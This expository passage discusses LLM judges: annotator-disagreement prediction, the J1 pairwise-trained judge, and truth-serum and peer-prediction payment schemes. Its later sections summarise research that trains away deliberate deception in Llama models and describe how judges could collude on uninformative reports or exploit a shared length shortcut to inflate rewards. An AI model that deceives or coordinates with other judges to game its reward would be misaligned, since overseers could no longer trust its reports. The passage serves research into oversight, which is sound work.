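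Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of people would apply a yes-or-no label, such as "hate speech". They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose training rewards verifiable answers, with chat models built on the same base models. Where people were most divided, the reasoning models predicted better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues also read a sample of outputs in which two of the models disagreed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds.

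This is weak evidence that rewarding a single correct answer teaches a model to ignore disagreement. As Whitehouse and colleagues note, the smaller R1 models learned by imitating R1's outputs, so they differ from the chat models in more than their reward. The models were also poor predictors overall. On every item in the most divided group, between a third and two thirds of people said yes, so always guessing 50 percent would be off by at most 17 percentage points. When predicting preferences between chatbot answers without seeing examples, the chat models using step-by-step reasoning were off by 20 points on average, and the reasoning models by 24.

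Predicting disagreement is a separate task from grading. A judge that follows the guideline closely could grade well but predict poorly how people's ratings will split. A reward based on those ratings scores only the prediction.

### What a 4 means when the labels are comparisons

Some judges learn to give scores without seeing any reference scores. The *J1* judge of Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, scores answers one at a time but learns only from which of two answers is better. The pairs didn't come from human raters. For general requests, the worse answer was a language model's response to a distorted version of the request, and for mathematics problems it was an answer that reached the wrong result.

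The judge's reward depends only on the order of the two scores, so scores of 4.0 and 4.1 get the same reward as scores of 0 and 10. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the scale can also differ between prompts without affecting the reward. An answer that scores 6 on one essay question therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 4 on another.

The particular numbers most likely come from the starting model's habits and the wording of the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another judge on the same pairs, but this one saw both answers and scored them together. Its scores clustered around a few values and had wider gaps than those of the judge that saw one answer at a time. The data were the same and both rewards depended only on order, so the labels can't explain the difference.

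A judge that sees only one answer from a pair does best when its scores rank answers by how likely each is to be the better one in its pair, at least if the two answers provide independent evidence. A high score can therefore reflect confidence as much as quality. For example, a plain answer that clearly addresses the request could deserve a higher score than an impressive one that might be responding to a distorted version of it.

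The judge can still rank answers well. On a benchmark of answers with known correctness, training the 8-billion-parameter judge raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 42.9 to 53.8 percent and reduced ties from 25.1 to 9.4 percent. But on its own, a 4 only means that the judge ranks the answer below those it would give a 5. A developer who wants to reject every answer below a 4 on the rubric therefore needs to know which of the judge's scores correspond to each grade. One option is to have people grade a sample of answers by the rubric and compare their grades with the judge's scores.

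### Paying for an opinion when there is no right answer

Economists have designed payments for questions whose answers nobody can check. Training could, in principle, use a similar scheme to reward the judge for reporting its own opinion that the padded answer deserves a 2, even if most raters would give it a 4.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Let x(k) be the share of people who actually chose answer k, and let m(k) be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A person who chooses k and predicts a share y(j) for each answer j receives

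ln[x(k)/m(k)] + Σ x(j) ln[y(j)/x(j)]

The second term is the logarithmic score for the prediction, so it is highest when the prediction is right. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of raters give the padded answer a 2, but raters predicted 25 percent on average. The minority who answered 2 receive ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 from the first term because people underestimated how common their answer was. If the other 60 percent answered 4 and the average prediction for 4 was 75 percent, they receive ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

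Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. People who hold an opinion have reason to think it is more common than others expect, because their own view is evidence about everyone else's. This argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same expectations and update them in the same way.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, doesn't ask for a forecast. It rewards a report for helping to predict someone else's. In one version, a judge receives

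ln P(the other report, given yours) − ln P(the other report)

Suppose two judges each think that an answer deserves either a 2 or a 4, and 60 percent of all opinions are 4s. If one judge thinks 4, there is a 75 percent chance that the other agrees. If one thinks 2, the chance is 62.5 percent. When the other judge is honest, a judge who thinks 2 receives an average reward of 0.10 for reporting 2 and −0.21 for reporting 4. Reporting the more popular score gives no advantage because the formula already accounts for its popularity.

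Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both judges always report 4, whatever they think, and the probabilities in the formula stay fixed, each gets a reward of ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22. Honest reporting averages only 0.07, so both judges would score higher by agreeing to give this uninformative report.

#### A test on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a version that removes this advantage. A separate model, the expert, supplies the probabilities and receives a logarithmic score for their accuracy. If everyone always reports 4, the expert learns to predict a 4 with certainty whether or not it has seen another report, so the reward falls to zero. Always reporting 4 is still an equilibrium, but honesty gives a higher reward. The paper states a theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty if all the models share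 the same prior expectations. If their expectations differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the groups of participants and experts are large and varied enough. Other equilibria can give the same reward as honesty. For example, if all the judges swap 2s and 4s, their reports are just as useful for predicting one another.

Length could cause trouble for peer prediction too, because the theorem treats each participant's information as one private answer, while all the judges can see how long a piece of work is. Suppose 60 percent of the pieces are long, and every judge gives long pieces a 4 and short ones a 2. If the expert can't see the pieces, each judge's average reward is 0.67, far more than the 0.07 for honesty. If the expert can see them and knows how length predicts the scores, it can forecast the reports without help, and the reward falls to zero. Peer prediction therefore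 discourages a shared shortcut only if the expert also knows about it.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of a model answer each question, with one instructed to deceive, and used an expert model with 135 million parameters to score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. It worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

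Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at distinguishing honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

These results are encouraging for questions with correct answers, but they don't show that peer prediction would make a judge report its own opinion on a 1–5 scale. Three of the four copies in the training experiment had no instruction to deceive, so the deceptive answers were in the minority. If most judges shared a preference for long answers, there would be no outside standard for identifying that preference as a mistake. Qiu and colleagues also leave the general problem of collusion unsolved, and copies of the same model may coordinate without agreeing to, because they tend to make the same errors.
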